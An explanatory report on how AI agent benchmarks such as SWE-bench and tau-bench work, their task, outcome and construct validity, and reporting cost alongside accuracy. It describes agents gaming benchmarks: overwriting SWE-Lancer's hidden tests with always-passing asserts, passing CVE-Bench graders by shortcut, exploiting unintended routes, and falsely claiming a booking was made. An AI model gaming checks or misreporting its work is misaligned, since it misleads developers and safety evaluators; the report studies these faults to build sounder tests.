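# Benchmarks for AI agents: why accuracy alone is not enough, and how to design better tests

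## What an agent benchmark consists of

An agent benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring how well an AI agent works. An *agent* here is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that acts over many steps. It calls tools such as a web search, a command line or a booking system, reads the results and picks its next action. Most benchmarks summarize the results as one number, *accuracy*, which is the share of tasks the agent completed.

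Two widely used benchmarks are SWE-bench, in which agents repair real software, and tau-bench (also written τ-bench), in which they handle customer service for a fictional airline or shop. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) describes a filtered version of SWE-bench as the de facto standard for software agents and tau-bench as the dominant benchmark for conversational agents.

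### The parts of an evaluation

A question-answering test is simple to run. The evaluator sends the model a question, the model returns a string, such as the letter C, and a function compares it with a reference answer. Nothing outside the model changes between question and answer. Some multiple-choice tests are even simpler. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) explains that on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, evaluators often skip the written answer and check the probability the model assigns to each letter.

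An agent changes things, so testing it takes more parts. The *task* is a single problem, such as fixing a bug or booking a passenger a seat, with a fixed starting point and a criterion of success. The *environment* is everything the agent can read or alter while it works, such as a folder of source code, a flight database or a customer. El Filali and Bedar count the written instructions, the tools and the initial state of the environment as parts of the input, so two evaluators who give the same instructions with different files are giving different tests.

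A language model on its own only produces text. The software that turns it into an agent is called the *scaffold*. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory and a control loop that runs each tool call the model writes, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the scaffold an "agent harness" and points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and scaffold together. The scaffold can greatly affect the results. On a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with an early scaffold that looked up relevant files and pasted them into the prompt, and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). To compare models alone, readers can use a ranking on the SWE-bench website in which every model runs in the same small scaffold, mini-SWE-agent.

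In this report, the *harness* is the evaluation software that prepares the environment, starts the agent, keeps the logs, triggers the grading and adds up the results. It also enforces the *budget*, which limits the tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write), steps, time or money the agent may use on a task. A *trial* is one attempt at a task. Models vary from run to run, so evaluators often run several trials of each task. A trial's *transcript* is the full record of its messages, tool calls and results.

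The *grader* then decides whether the trial succeeded. Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible. A second language model can judge open-ended work such as a research report, but evaluators need to calibrate it against human judgement. Human experts are the slowest and most expensive option. A grader can examine the transcript or the final state of the environment, which may lead to different verdicts. For example, an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. Finally, the harness combines the verdicts into a *score*.

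The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, covers simpler tests and leaves agent evaluations to other guides. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the configuration of the sandbox, the sealed-off computer in which the agent works.

### A SWE-bench task from start to finish

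*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug in a project opens an *issue*. Another programmer writes a fix and submits it as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve. The history of a well-run project therefore contains thousands of problems paired with their solutions.

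One such issue concerned SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The function `kernS` crashed when a user gave it the text "(2*x)/(x-1)", because the code read the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The pull request that resolved the issue fixed the code and added a test that checks that `kernS` turns this text into the right algebraic expression.

To make a task from a case like this, Jimenez and colleagues rewound the repository (the project's folder of code) to its state just before the pull request. The pull request's changes to test files became the hidden tests, and its other changes became the reference solution, or "gold patch". The problem statement consists of the issue's title and text, plus any comments posted before work on the fix began, since later comments might give the solution away.

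Jimenez and colleagues then ran the tests twice, first without the reference solution and then with it. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second are fail-to-pass tests, which show whether a change fixes the bug. Tests that passed both times are pass-to-pass tests, or regression tests, which show whether a change has broken something that used to work. They discarded any candidate that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install or run. They kept 2,294 tasks from 93,139 pull requests in 12 Python projects, including 386 tasks from SymPy's 11,928 pull requests.

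The agent receives the issue and the old repository but never sees the tests. Much of the work is finding the code to change. An average repository in the set has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, while the median reference solution changes around 15 lines, usually in one function. On the SymPy task, an agent might run the failing line to reproduce the crash, search for `kernS`, read the function, edit it and run the line again. In the first experiments, in 2023, models could not search the repository or run code. A retrieval program chose some files, and the model had to write its change in one go. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45.

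To grade an agent's change, the harness restores the original repository, installs it with the right version of its dependencies, adds the hidden tests, applies the change and runs the tests. If the change does not apply cleanly, the harness tries to repair its formatting and apply it again, and a second failure scores zero. Otherwise the task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The agent's code does not have to resemble the reference solution.

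Most developers came to report scores on a version called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work autonomously, but suspected that some tasks were impossible, which would make models look less capable than they were. Together with the creators of SWE-bench, it hired 93 experienced Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Each developer first had to pass an onboarding test. Three of them independently reviewed each task, mainly to judge whether the issue said clearly enough what a solution must do and whether the fail-to-pass tests would accept all valid solutions. They rated the severity of each of these two problems from 0 (no problem) to 3, and could flag other serious defects.

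OpenAI removed every task that any of the three reviewers had given a 2 or a 3 on either question, as well as tasks with another major flaw. This removed 68.3% of the sample. Reviewers had flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject good solutions, with some tasks flagged for both. OpenAI admitted that the filter was probably too strict, but preferred to lose some sound tasks. It kept 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, including as many as possible of those that would take a developer more than an hour. The SymPy task passed, with a severity of 0 on both questions. GPT-4o had solved 16% of the original benchmark with its best scaffold, and it solved 33.2% of the new one. Part of that rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible ones. OpenAI's *Why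 SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports faults in the 500 that the filter missed.

### A tau-bench task from start to finish

A SWE-bench agent gets all its instructions at the start. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that have to get information from a customer while following a company's rules. Its simulated airline has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent cannot open the database directly and works through 13 tools, six of which change records. It also receives the airline's written policy. A second language model plays the customer, following a script that the agent never sees.

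In the script for one of the 50 airline tasks, a customer named Mia Li wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy and not before 11 a.m. Li prefers a direct flight but will accept one stop, and takes the cheapest if there are several options. Li has three bags, wants no insurance and hopes to pay with two travel certificates. If only one is allowed, Li wants to use the larger one and put the rest on a particular credit card. Li is also instructed not to volunteer any information, so the agent must ask for it.

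Yao and colleagues print a successful trial by GPT-4o. The agent asks for a user ID and the details of the trip, then looks up the profile, which shows gold membership and certificates for $100 and $250. It searches for direct flights and finds two, both early in the morning. The customer mentions the 11 a.m. limit only after the agent offers these. A second search finds four routes through Atlanta. The cheapest costs $204 but leaves at 7 a.m. Two leave in the evening, for $255 and $261, and the customer picks the $255 one. When the customer asks to use both certificates, the agent explains that the policy allows one per reservation, and proposes using the larger certificate and charging the remaining $5 to the card. The customer agrees, the agent makes the booking, and the customer ends the conversation. The agent took 11 of the 30 actions allowed, and four of the 11 were tool calls.

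Each task comes with a reference list of the database changes a correct agent would make, in this case a single booking with these flights, this passenger, these payments, three bags and no bag fees. The grader compares the final database with the one those changes would produce, regardless of the steps the agent took. An agent could ask its questions in a different order and still pass, but it would fail if it charged Li for a bag. The booking tool would not block that charge, because the agent itself has to work out from the policy that gold members in economy check three bags free.

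Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer something, such as the size of a refund, and there the grader searches the agent's messages for the right figures. The result is a product of two terms, each 0 or 1:

reward = (final database matches) × (required information appears)

This method works only if each task has exactly one correct ending. Yao and colleagues therefore drafted each script, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and rewrote whatever was ambiguous, repeating this until they found only one possible outcome. That is why Li's script is so detailed about certificates and cards. The benchmark has since gained a telecom domain, in which the customer also has tools and the agent must guide them through fixing a phone. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, notes that some invalid tasks remain despite revisions.

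### What accuracy averages over

Suppose a benchmark has *m* tasks, and the agent succeeds in *c* of its *n* trials on a given task. Accuracy is the mean of *c*/*n* over the *m* tasks. With one trial per task, accuracy is the share of tasks solved. Yao and colleagues ran at least three trials per task, and GPT-4o scored 35.2% on the airline tasks and 61.2% on the retail ones.

A benchmark score is an average, first over trials, which vary by chance because of the agent and, in tau-bench, the simulated customer, and then over tasks, usually with equal weight. In SWE-bench Verified, each of the 196 bugs that would take a developer under 15 minutes to fix counts as much as each of the 45 that would take over an hour. Sources that supply more tasks also have more influence on the score. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 850 of the original 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, or 37%. If a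 benchmark has several domains, the score also depends on how they are combined. For tau-bench, Yao and colleagues gave the airline and the shop equal weight and reported an overall 48.2% for GPT-4o. The shop has 115 tasks and the airline has 50, so weighting by task would have given about 53%.

Even the list of tasks can differ between evaluators. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own computers.

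A reader may also want to know how an agent would perform on tasks outside the list, for example when choosing one to repair their own company's code. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. An evaluator can estimate both from the same results, but the estimate of generalized accuracy is less certain because it must account for chance in which questions were included.

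### Who uses the scores

Model developers use agent benchmarks most. During development, they run a fixed set of tasks to check whether a change has broken something, and for that purpose the trend in scores matters more than their level. Anthropic recommends keeping both hard test sets with a low pass rate, which give engineers something to improve, and regression sets that the agent should pass nearly every time. Descript, whose agent edits video, runs separate sets for quality and for regressions. Companies that build products on other firms' models use the same tests to decide whether to switch when a new model comes out. According to Anthropic, a team with good tests can do this in days, while a team without them faces weeks of manual checking. Developers also publish scores when they release a model, and SWE-bench Verified became a standard part of those announcements.

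Buyers use published results to choose between products. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports, and expects the results to inform what organizations buy and how they use it. El Filali and Bedar add that results can also determine whether an organization deploys an agent, lets it act with less supervision, or withdraws an update.

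Safety evaluators want to know whether a model is becoming capable of something dangerous. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks. For this purpose, a score that is too low can do more harm than one that is too high, because it may lead a developer to release a model with too few precautions. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art, but providers can choose the benchmark.

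## The argument that accuracy alone is not enough

Developers, buyers and safety evaluators all treat a benchmark score as evidence of what an agent can do. The score is good evidence only if the tasks require the ability being measured (task validity), the grader recognizes success (outcome validity), and the tasks resemble the work they have in mind (construct validity).

### Task, outcome and construct validity

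Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, define two of these terms. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark targets. *Outcome validity* means that the grader marks a trial as successful if, and only if, the agent did the task. Together they form a chain:

agent has the ability ⇔ agent completes the task ⇔ grader records a success

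Task validity fails if an agent that lacks the ability being tested can finish the task by a shortcut, or if a fault in the environment stops an agent that has the ability. Outcome validity fails if the grader passes a wrong solution (*false acceptance*) or fails a correct one (*false rejection*).

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, had a task-validity failure that let an agent score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Its agents work by running Python scripts that can read and write files, and the benchmark kept its tests on the same file system in a password-protected ZIP archive. An agent could list and overwrite the archive's contents without the password, so it could replace every test with a line such as `assert 1 == 1`, which always passes.

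For outcome validity, Zhu and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench Verified. In Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values failed when some values were missing. The hidden test blanks out the same rows in both columns. One agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then differed in length, so it breaks whenever a value is missing from only one column. The test has no such case, so the grader accepted the patch.

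A benchmark could pass both kinds of check and still mislead, because its tasks may poorly represent the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes *construct validity*, a term from psychological testing, as "the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence" for claims about that ability. Read broadly, the term also covers faulty graders, but here it refers only to whether the tasks represent the ability.

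*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues compared tau-bench's simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the benchmark's retail tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The mismatch was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. A company trying to predict how an agent will serve its customers would face this problem even if every task were solvable and the grader never made a mistake.

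Construct validity is harder to check than the other two because abilities can't be observed directly. One approach is to compare benchmarks with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on several tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with scores on tests of different abilities. Many developers offer no evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found such evidence in 53.4% of the articles. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

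### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned task and outcome validity into a list of checks, the *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*. It has ten checks on tasks, 20 on outcomes and 13 on reporting. Which outcome checks apply depends on how a benchmark grades agents. To write the list, they studied 17 agent benchmarks, chosen from those that eight large AI developers had used to present models between January 2024 and March 2025 and from winners of academic awards. They also drew on published reports of faults, advice from software testing and their own experience.

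They then audited ten open-source benchmarks, giving one point for each check passed, and ran experiments to measure the effect of some of the faults. The table shows the percentage of applicable checks each benchmark passed, as reported on the study's website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

| Benchmark | What agents do | Task validity | Outcome validity | Reporting |
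|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MLE-bench | Enter machine-learning competitions | 90 | 100 | 92 |
| Cybench | Solve cybersecurity challenges | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| GAIA | Answer questions as a general assistant | 60 | 100 | 54 |
| tau-bench | Serve customers | 100 | 50 | 46 |
| OSWorld | Operate a computer | 80 | 67 | 46 |
| SWE-Lancer | Add features and fix bugs | 80 | 50 | 54 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software | 100 | 50 | 31 |
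| BIRD | Turn questions into database queries | 60 | 50 | 46 |
| WebArena | Carry out requests on websites | 40 | 50 | 46 |
| KernelBench | Write fast code for graphics processors | 80 | 0 | 54 |

Seven of the ten benchmarks failed at least one check on task validity, seven failed at least one on outcome validity, and all ten failed at least one on reporting. These counts include both serious and minor faults. MLE-bench, for example, is counted as having a task-validity problem only because its prompt omits the versions of tools such as Python. The scoring is also inconsistent. The article's main text criticizes WebArena for using a language model as a judge without validating its accuracy, but the appendix gives it a point for evaluating that accuracy.

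The audit provides little evidence about construct validity. Its relevant checks cover whether developers have stated what they are evaluating and how the tasks relate to it. All ten had done so, but a developer can state a connection without showing that it exists.

The measured effects on scores are stronger evidence than the pass counts. KernelBench tests code on random numbers but never varies the shape of the data or its layout in memory, which inflated the rate of correct solutions by 31 percentage points. OSWorld underestimated performance because some of its graders look for particular elements on live websites, and changes to those sites had broken 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score on those tasks by 28 points. They estimate that WebArena overstated performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

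### The agent that does nothing

The audit's best-known finding concerns tau-bench, where some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see that the rules do not allow a refund, and refuse.

When the correct response to a task is a refusal, the reference list of database changes is empty. If the task also requires no particular information in the reply, an agent that leaves the database alone gets 1 on both terms of the tau-bench reward, so it passes even if it ends the conversation immediately. Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks, and that repeating the trials doesn't change its result. A second trivial agent, which replies with everything in the database, scores 40% and 9.6% because it also passes a few tasks in which the grader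 searches the reply for a piece of text.

GPT-4o scored 35.2% on the airline tasks, less than the agent that does nothing. GPT-4o could complete bookings that the do-nothing agent could not, so its lower score does not make it the worse agent. But readers cannot tell from the 35.2% alone how much of it came from bookings and how much from tasks that required no action. The problem is smaller for the retail tasks, where GPT-4o scored 61.2% and doing nothing scores only 6%.

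Zhu and colleagues call this fault a failure of task validity in their introduction, because an agent that knows nothing about airline tickets can pass. In their scorecard, however, they give tau-bench full marks for task validity and deduct points for outcome validity. Which label fits depends on what counts as doing the task. If leaving the database unchanged is enough, the agent did the task without the ability being tested, which is a failure of task validity. The failure is one of outcome validity if the agent had to refuse the customer's request for the right reason, because the grader then passed an agent that had not done the task.

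Running a trivial agent is an easy way to find such faults. For nine of the ten audited benchmarks, the developers had published no results for such an agent. Only GAIA's developers had done so, by reporting how well a search engine did.

### CVE-Bench and the size of the errors

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench during its development. In this benchmark, agents try to break into web applications with known security flaws, and succeed if they carry out one of several specified attacks.

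One attack extracts information from a database by telling it to pause if a guess is correct and timing the reply. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log. But the log includes the command even if the database never executes it, so agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query. This inflated measured performance by 32.5%. Another attack tricks the application into contacting a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, so agents could pass by contacting it directly. Preventing this lowered success rates by 10%.

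The study's main claim is that the checklist reduced overestimation on CVE-Bench by 33% in absolute terms, which matches the effect of the flaw in the timing attack. Cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. However, CVE-Bench was a favorable case for the checklist because several of the study's authors had also built the benchmark and knew its code well. Other developers might find fewer faults with the same list.

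The study also claims that faulty benchmarks can misstate performance "by up to 100% in relative terms". For an overestimate, the claim makes sense as a share of the reported score:

relative error = (reported score − true score) / reported score

An agent that overwrites SWE-Lancer's tests has a reported score of 100% but a true score of 0%, so the relative error is 100% of the reported score. An agent that does nothing scores 38% on tau-bench. Its true score is also 0%, so the relative error is again 100%, although the absolute error is only 38 points. If a grader rejects every correct solution, it underestimates the agent's score by 100% of the true score.

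These overestimates are worst cases, produced by agents built only to expose a flaw. Errors in ordinary agents' scores are usually smaller. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that weak tests had inflated agents' performance on SWE-bench Verified by roughly 2%.

### Whether the losses multiply

A benchmark can have several of these problems at once. Caban proposes that the losses multiply:

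V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

Each V is a number from 0 to 1. V₁ measures how closely the benchmark's mix of tasks matches an ideal mix for the ability. V₂ measures how well agents' results with simulated users match their results with real ones. V₃ measures how far the grader agrees with an independent reference, such as human judgement, after correcting for chance. If a benchmark loses 30% of its validity through its tasks, 20% through its simulated users and 25% through its grader, it keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42, although no single stage lost more than 30%. Caban suggests independently validating a benchmark at or below 0.50 before basing consequential deployment decisions on it, and redesigning one at or below 0.30.

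Caban presents the formula, which assumes that the losses are independent, as a conceptual model rather than a proved theorem. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, 30 are unsuitable, 20 have an unrealistic customer and 25 have a faulty grader. About 42 tasks are sound if the faults are independent, 70 if they overlap as much as possible, and only 25 if they never overlap. So if validity means the share of sound tasks, the product is not an upper limit on validity when faults cluster.

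V₃ is also hard to apply because it measures agreement between raters, while tau-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench each grade with a fixed rule and no second rater. Such a rule can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Caban gives the example of a grader that checks answers about the capital of France for the word "Paris", and so accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is". WebArena uses a language model to grade some tasks, but nobody has published a comparison of that grader with people. Caban therefore does not calculate a total for any of the paper's five benchmark configurations.

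The estimates for the other terms are also shaky. Caban sets V₁ for tau-bench's retail tasks at 0.62 by subtracting a do-nothing agent's 38% score from 1, but that score comes from the airline tasks. The retail score of 6% would give a V₁ of 0.94. Multiplying by Caban's V₂ of 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English would then give 0.83 instead of 0.55. For SWE-bench, Caban derives a V₁ of 0.59 from the roughly 41% of leaderboard positions that changed after researchers added better tests. Zhu and colleagues, Caban's source, give that share as 40.9% in an appendix but 24% in their introduction. They also report in the appendix that wrong patches could pass on 5.3% of the tasks, which would put V₁ near 0.95. The model is a useful reminder that small faults at several stages can add up, but its numbers are too uncertain for the thresholds of 0.50 and 0.30 to guide a decision.

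### Why the problem may grow as agents improve

Everything so far applies to agents of any strength. The case against relying on accuracy alone goes further and holds that the figure becomes less informative as agents get better. It has four premises:

1. A stronger agent can turn more budget into more successes.
2. A stronger agent is better at finding answers and shortcuts.
3. As true failures become rare, grader mistakes make up more of the failures on record.
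4. People trust a stronger agent with longer unsupervised work, in which rare failures matter.

If these claims hold, readers of a strong agent's score also need to know what the agent spent, how it got its answers, how often the grader was wrong, and how consistently the agent succeeds.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, and that newer models gain disproportionately from larger budgets, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. But in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger budget brought one model only negligible gains on Cybench, and *BeyondSWE* (2026) reports that coding agents often spend extra tokens on repeated exploration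 and failed repairs. The benefit of larger budgets is best read as a tendency across generations of models, with large differences between individual models.

Whether stronger agents find more shortcuts is also an empirical question. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score is evidence of an ability only as long as success requires that ability. An audit of 2,385 transcripts from 15 agent benchmarks, reported in the paper, found agents exploiting unintended routes to a high score. To show that stronger agents do this more, researchers also need to compare weaker and stronger agents on the same tasks.

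The point about grader mistakes is mostly arithmetic. Let *s* be the share of trials in which the agent truly succeeds, and *r* the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects. If the grader never accepts a wrong solution, then

share of recorded failures that are grader mistakes = *sr* / (1 − *s* + *sr*)

Suppose the grader rejects 5% of correct solutions. If an agent truly succeeds 20% of the time, about 1% of its recorded failures are grader mistakes. At a true success rate of 90% the share is 31%, and at 98% it is 71%. Whether the rejection rate stays roughly constant as agents improve is an empirical question. It could fall if developers repair their tests, or rise if stronger agents find valid solutions that the tests do not anticipate. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many apparent agent failures are faults in the benchmark.

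False acceptances affect weak agents in the same way. If an agent correctly solves 2% of tasks and the grader accepts 5% of wrong solutions, 71% of the agent's recorded successes are false. So a low score is not necessarily more trustworthy than a high one, although the likely error is different.

The premise about trust combines an empirical claim about how people use agents with a judgement about which failures matter. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete has been doubling in a matter of months, which makes longer assignments more practical. A benchmark cannot show whether companies and users then supervise agents less. How much a failure matters depends on the job. An agent with a 2% failure rate makes about 20 mistakes in 1,000 tasks, which may be acceptable if it drafts text that a person will edit, but may not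 be if it issues refunds or deletes files with nobody watching.

### The case for a single figure

Accuracy has real advantages. It is simple to compute and explain, and anyone can compare two agents that attempted the same tasks under the same budget. Imperfect grading does not necessarily spoil the comparison. If *a* is the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepts, then

reported accuracy = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *r* − *a*)*s*

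If *r* and *a* are the same for all agents and add up to less than 1, an agent with a higher true success rate also has a higher expected score. With both at 5%, true rates of 60% and 70% become expected scores of 59% and 68%, so the grader's mistakes narrow the gap from 10 points to 9.

Scores have also tracked progress between generations of models. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on simulated cyberattacks and found that each generation outperformed the one before at a fixed token budget. In a 32-step attack on a corporate network, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. This measure isn't strictly accuracy, because it gives credit for partial progress, but it is a single figure that puts the generations in the expected order. Such a figure may be nearly all a developer needs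 to tell whether a new model is better than the last one.

The defence depends on a fixed budget, however, which someone has to choose. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at low, medium and high reasoning budgets, counting a task as solved only if the agent passed it in all three trials. GPT-5.4 led at every budget, and its score varied by only 3.7 points. Gemini's score rose by 23.6 points from the low budget to the high one, a change large enough that it could alter Gemini's rank among other models. In this pair the weaker model gained more from the extra budget, contrary to the tendency in the first premise. A cap in dollars can matter even more. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% with $1 per task and 55.2% with $50.

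The defence also requires the grader to treat all agents alike. The do-nothing agent outscored GPT-4o on tau-bench's airline tasks because it benefited more from a fault. If stronger agents are better at finding shortcuts, *a* rises with ability, and part of the apparent improvement between generations is false.

Finally, a correct ranking shows which agent is better, but many decisions depend on whether an agent is good enough. An airline can use a ranking to choose between two agents. To decide whether the better one may handle refunds without supervision, it needs to know how often that agent fails with real customers and how much harm those failures cause.

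## Cost and computing budget

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing the budget used to achieve it, because a developer can often raise the score by spending more. The simplest way is to let the agent try a task again.

### A worked example of retrying

A hypothetical agent has a 50% chance of solving any given task on each attempt, and each attempt costs $0.10. A checker detects whether an attempt worked, and the agent stops after its first success or its third attempt. It fails only if all three attempts fail, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. It always makes a first attempt, makes a second 50% of the time and makes a third 25% of the time, so the expected cost is $0.10 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = $0.175 per task.

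A second invented agent, which drafts a plan, criticizes its own work and revises it, scores 88% and costs $1.50 per task. It ranks first on accuracy by half a point, but costs more than eight times as much. With a fourth try, the simple agent would reach 93.75% for less than $0.19. Someone who saw only the 88% might credit the planning and self-criticism with a gain that repeated tries would also have produced.

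If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, then with up to *k* tries

accuracy = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

expected cost = *c* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] / *p*

These formulas assume a perfect checker. Some tasks supply a fairly good one. Programming contests publish example tests, and an agent trying to steal a password can see whether the password works. But a SWE-bench agent never sees the hidden tests, so it has to write its own. In tau-bench, the agent may already have changed a reservation by the time anyone notices a mistake.

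Without a checker, a developer can run the agent several times and submit the most common answer, but this majority voting helps much less. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the MATH set of mathematics problems. Accuracy with majority voting levelled off near 43%, while the share of problems with at least one correct sample reached 98%.

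A checker that makes mistakes puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose it rejects a share *r* of correct attempts and accepts a share *a* of wrong ones, and the agent submits the first attempt that passes. The chance that an attempt passes is *q* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*, and Iyengar's formula becomes

accuracy = [*p*(1 − *r*) / *q*] × [1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*]

The first factor is the share of accepted attempts that are correct, and more tries cannot raise it. If the checker in the example accepts 10% of wrong attempts and rejects no correct ones, three tries give a success rate of 82.6% instead of 87.5%, and unlimited tries give 90.9%. With the same checker, an agent that succeeds on only 5% of attempts can reach at most 34.5%.

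Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found such ceilings on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. They used the original tests as the checker and a more thorough set to see which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. When the researchers subtracted points for accepting a wrong program, the best number of tries was often below ten, and it could be zero if a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good.

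The example also assumes that every task is equally hard and that attempts are independent. At the opposite extreme, an agent with 50% accuracy always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Three tries would leave its accuracy at 50% and raise its expected cost to $0.20. Real agents fall in between. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH problems 27% of the time on average, which would imply 96% accuracy after ten tries if all problems were equally hard. Iyengar puts the true figure at 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

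### Simple baselines and the Pareto frontier

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) made an influential case for reporting cost alongside agents' accuracy. They re-ran three published agents on HumanEval: LDB, LATS and Reflexion. All three run the code they write and respond to failures. LDB debugs the program, LATS explores alternative solutions, and Reflexion writes a critique before it tries again.

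The researchers compared them with three much simpler strategies, each using the example tests in the problem description as a checker:

- *Retry* calls the same model up to five times.
- *Warming* does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random.
- *Escalation* starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones when the code fails.

The table shows average accuracy and total cost over five runs of the 164 problems, at April 2024 prices.

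| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9 | 0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6 | 1.93 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2 | 2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0 | 2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8 | 3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3 | 6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0 | 134.50 |

Warming did about as well as the best elaborate agent at 39% of the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored five points lower. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the evidence did not show that planning, reflection or debugging caused the gains developers attributed to them. They argue that researchers should control for cost even if they care only about which designs work.

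However, HumanEval is unusually well suited to retrying. Its problems are short, the version used here includes example tests for all of them, and GPT-4 already solved nearly 90% in one attempt. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate methods might help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

They plot each agent's accuracy against its cost and draw the *Pareto frontier*. An agent is on the frontier if every cheaper agent is less accurate and every more accurate agent costs more. Retry is off the frontier because warming is both cheaper and more accurate.

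Kapoor and colleagues also require the frontier to be convex, so it runs in straight lines between agents and never bends inwards, because a user can mix two agents by sending each task to one of them at random. For example, sending 76% of tasks to warming and the rest to escalation would cost about $1.93 and get 91.2% right. A single attempt with GPT-4 costs the same and scores 89.6%, so it falls below the line, even though no single agent in the table beats it on both measures. A user who has to choose one agent for everything can instead draw the frontier as a staircase showing the best accuracy available at or below each price.

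When scores are close, an agent can land on the frontier by luck. LDB with GPT-4 averaged 0.1 points higher than warming, which would extend the frontier if we considered only average scores. But its five runs ranged from 92.1% to 94.5% and warming's from 92.1% to 93.9%, so the evidence does not show that spending the extra $3.91 improved accuracy.

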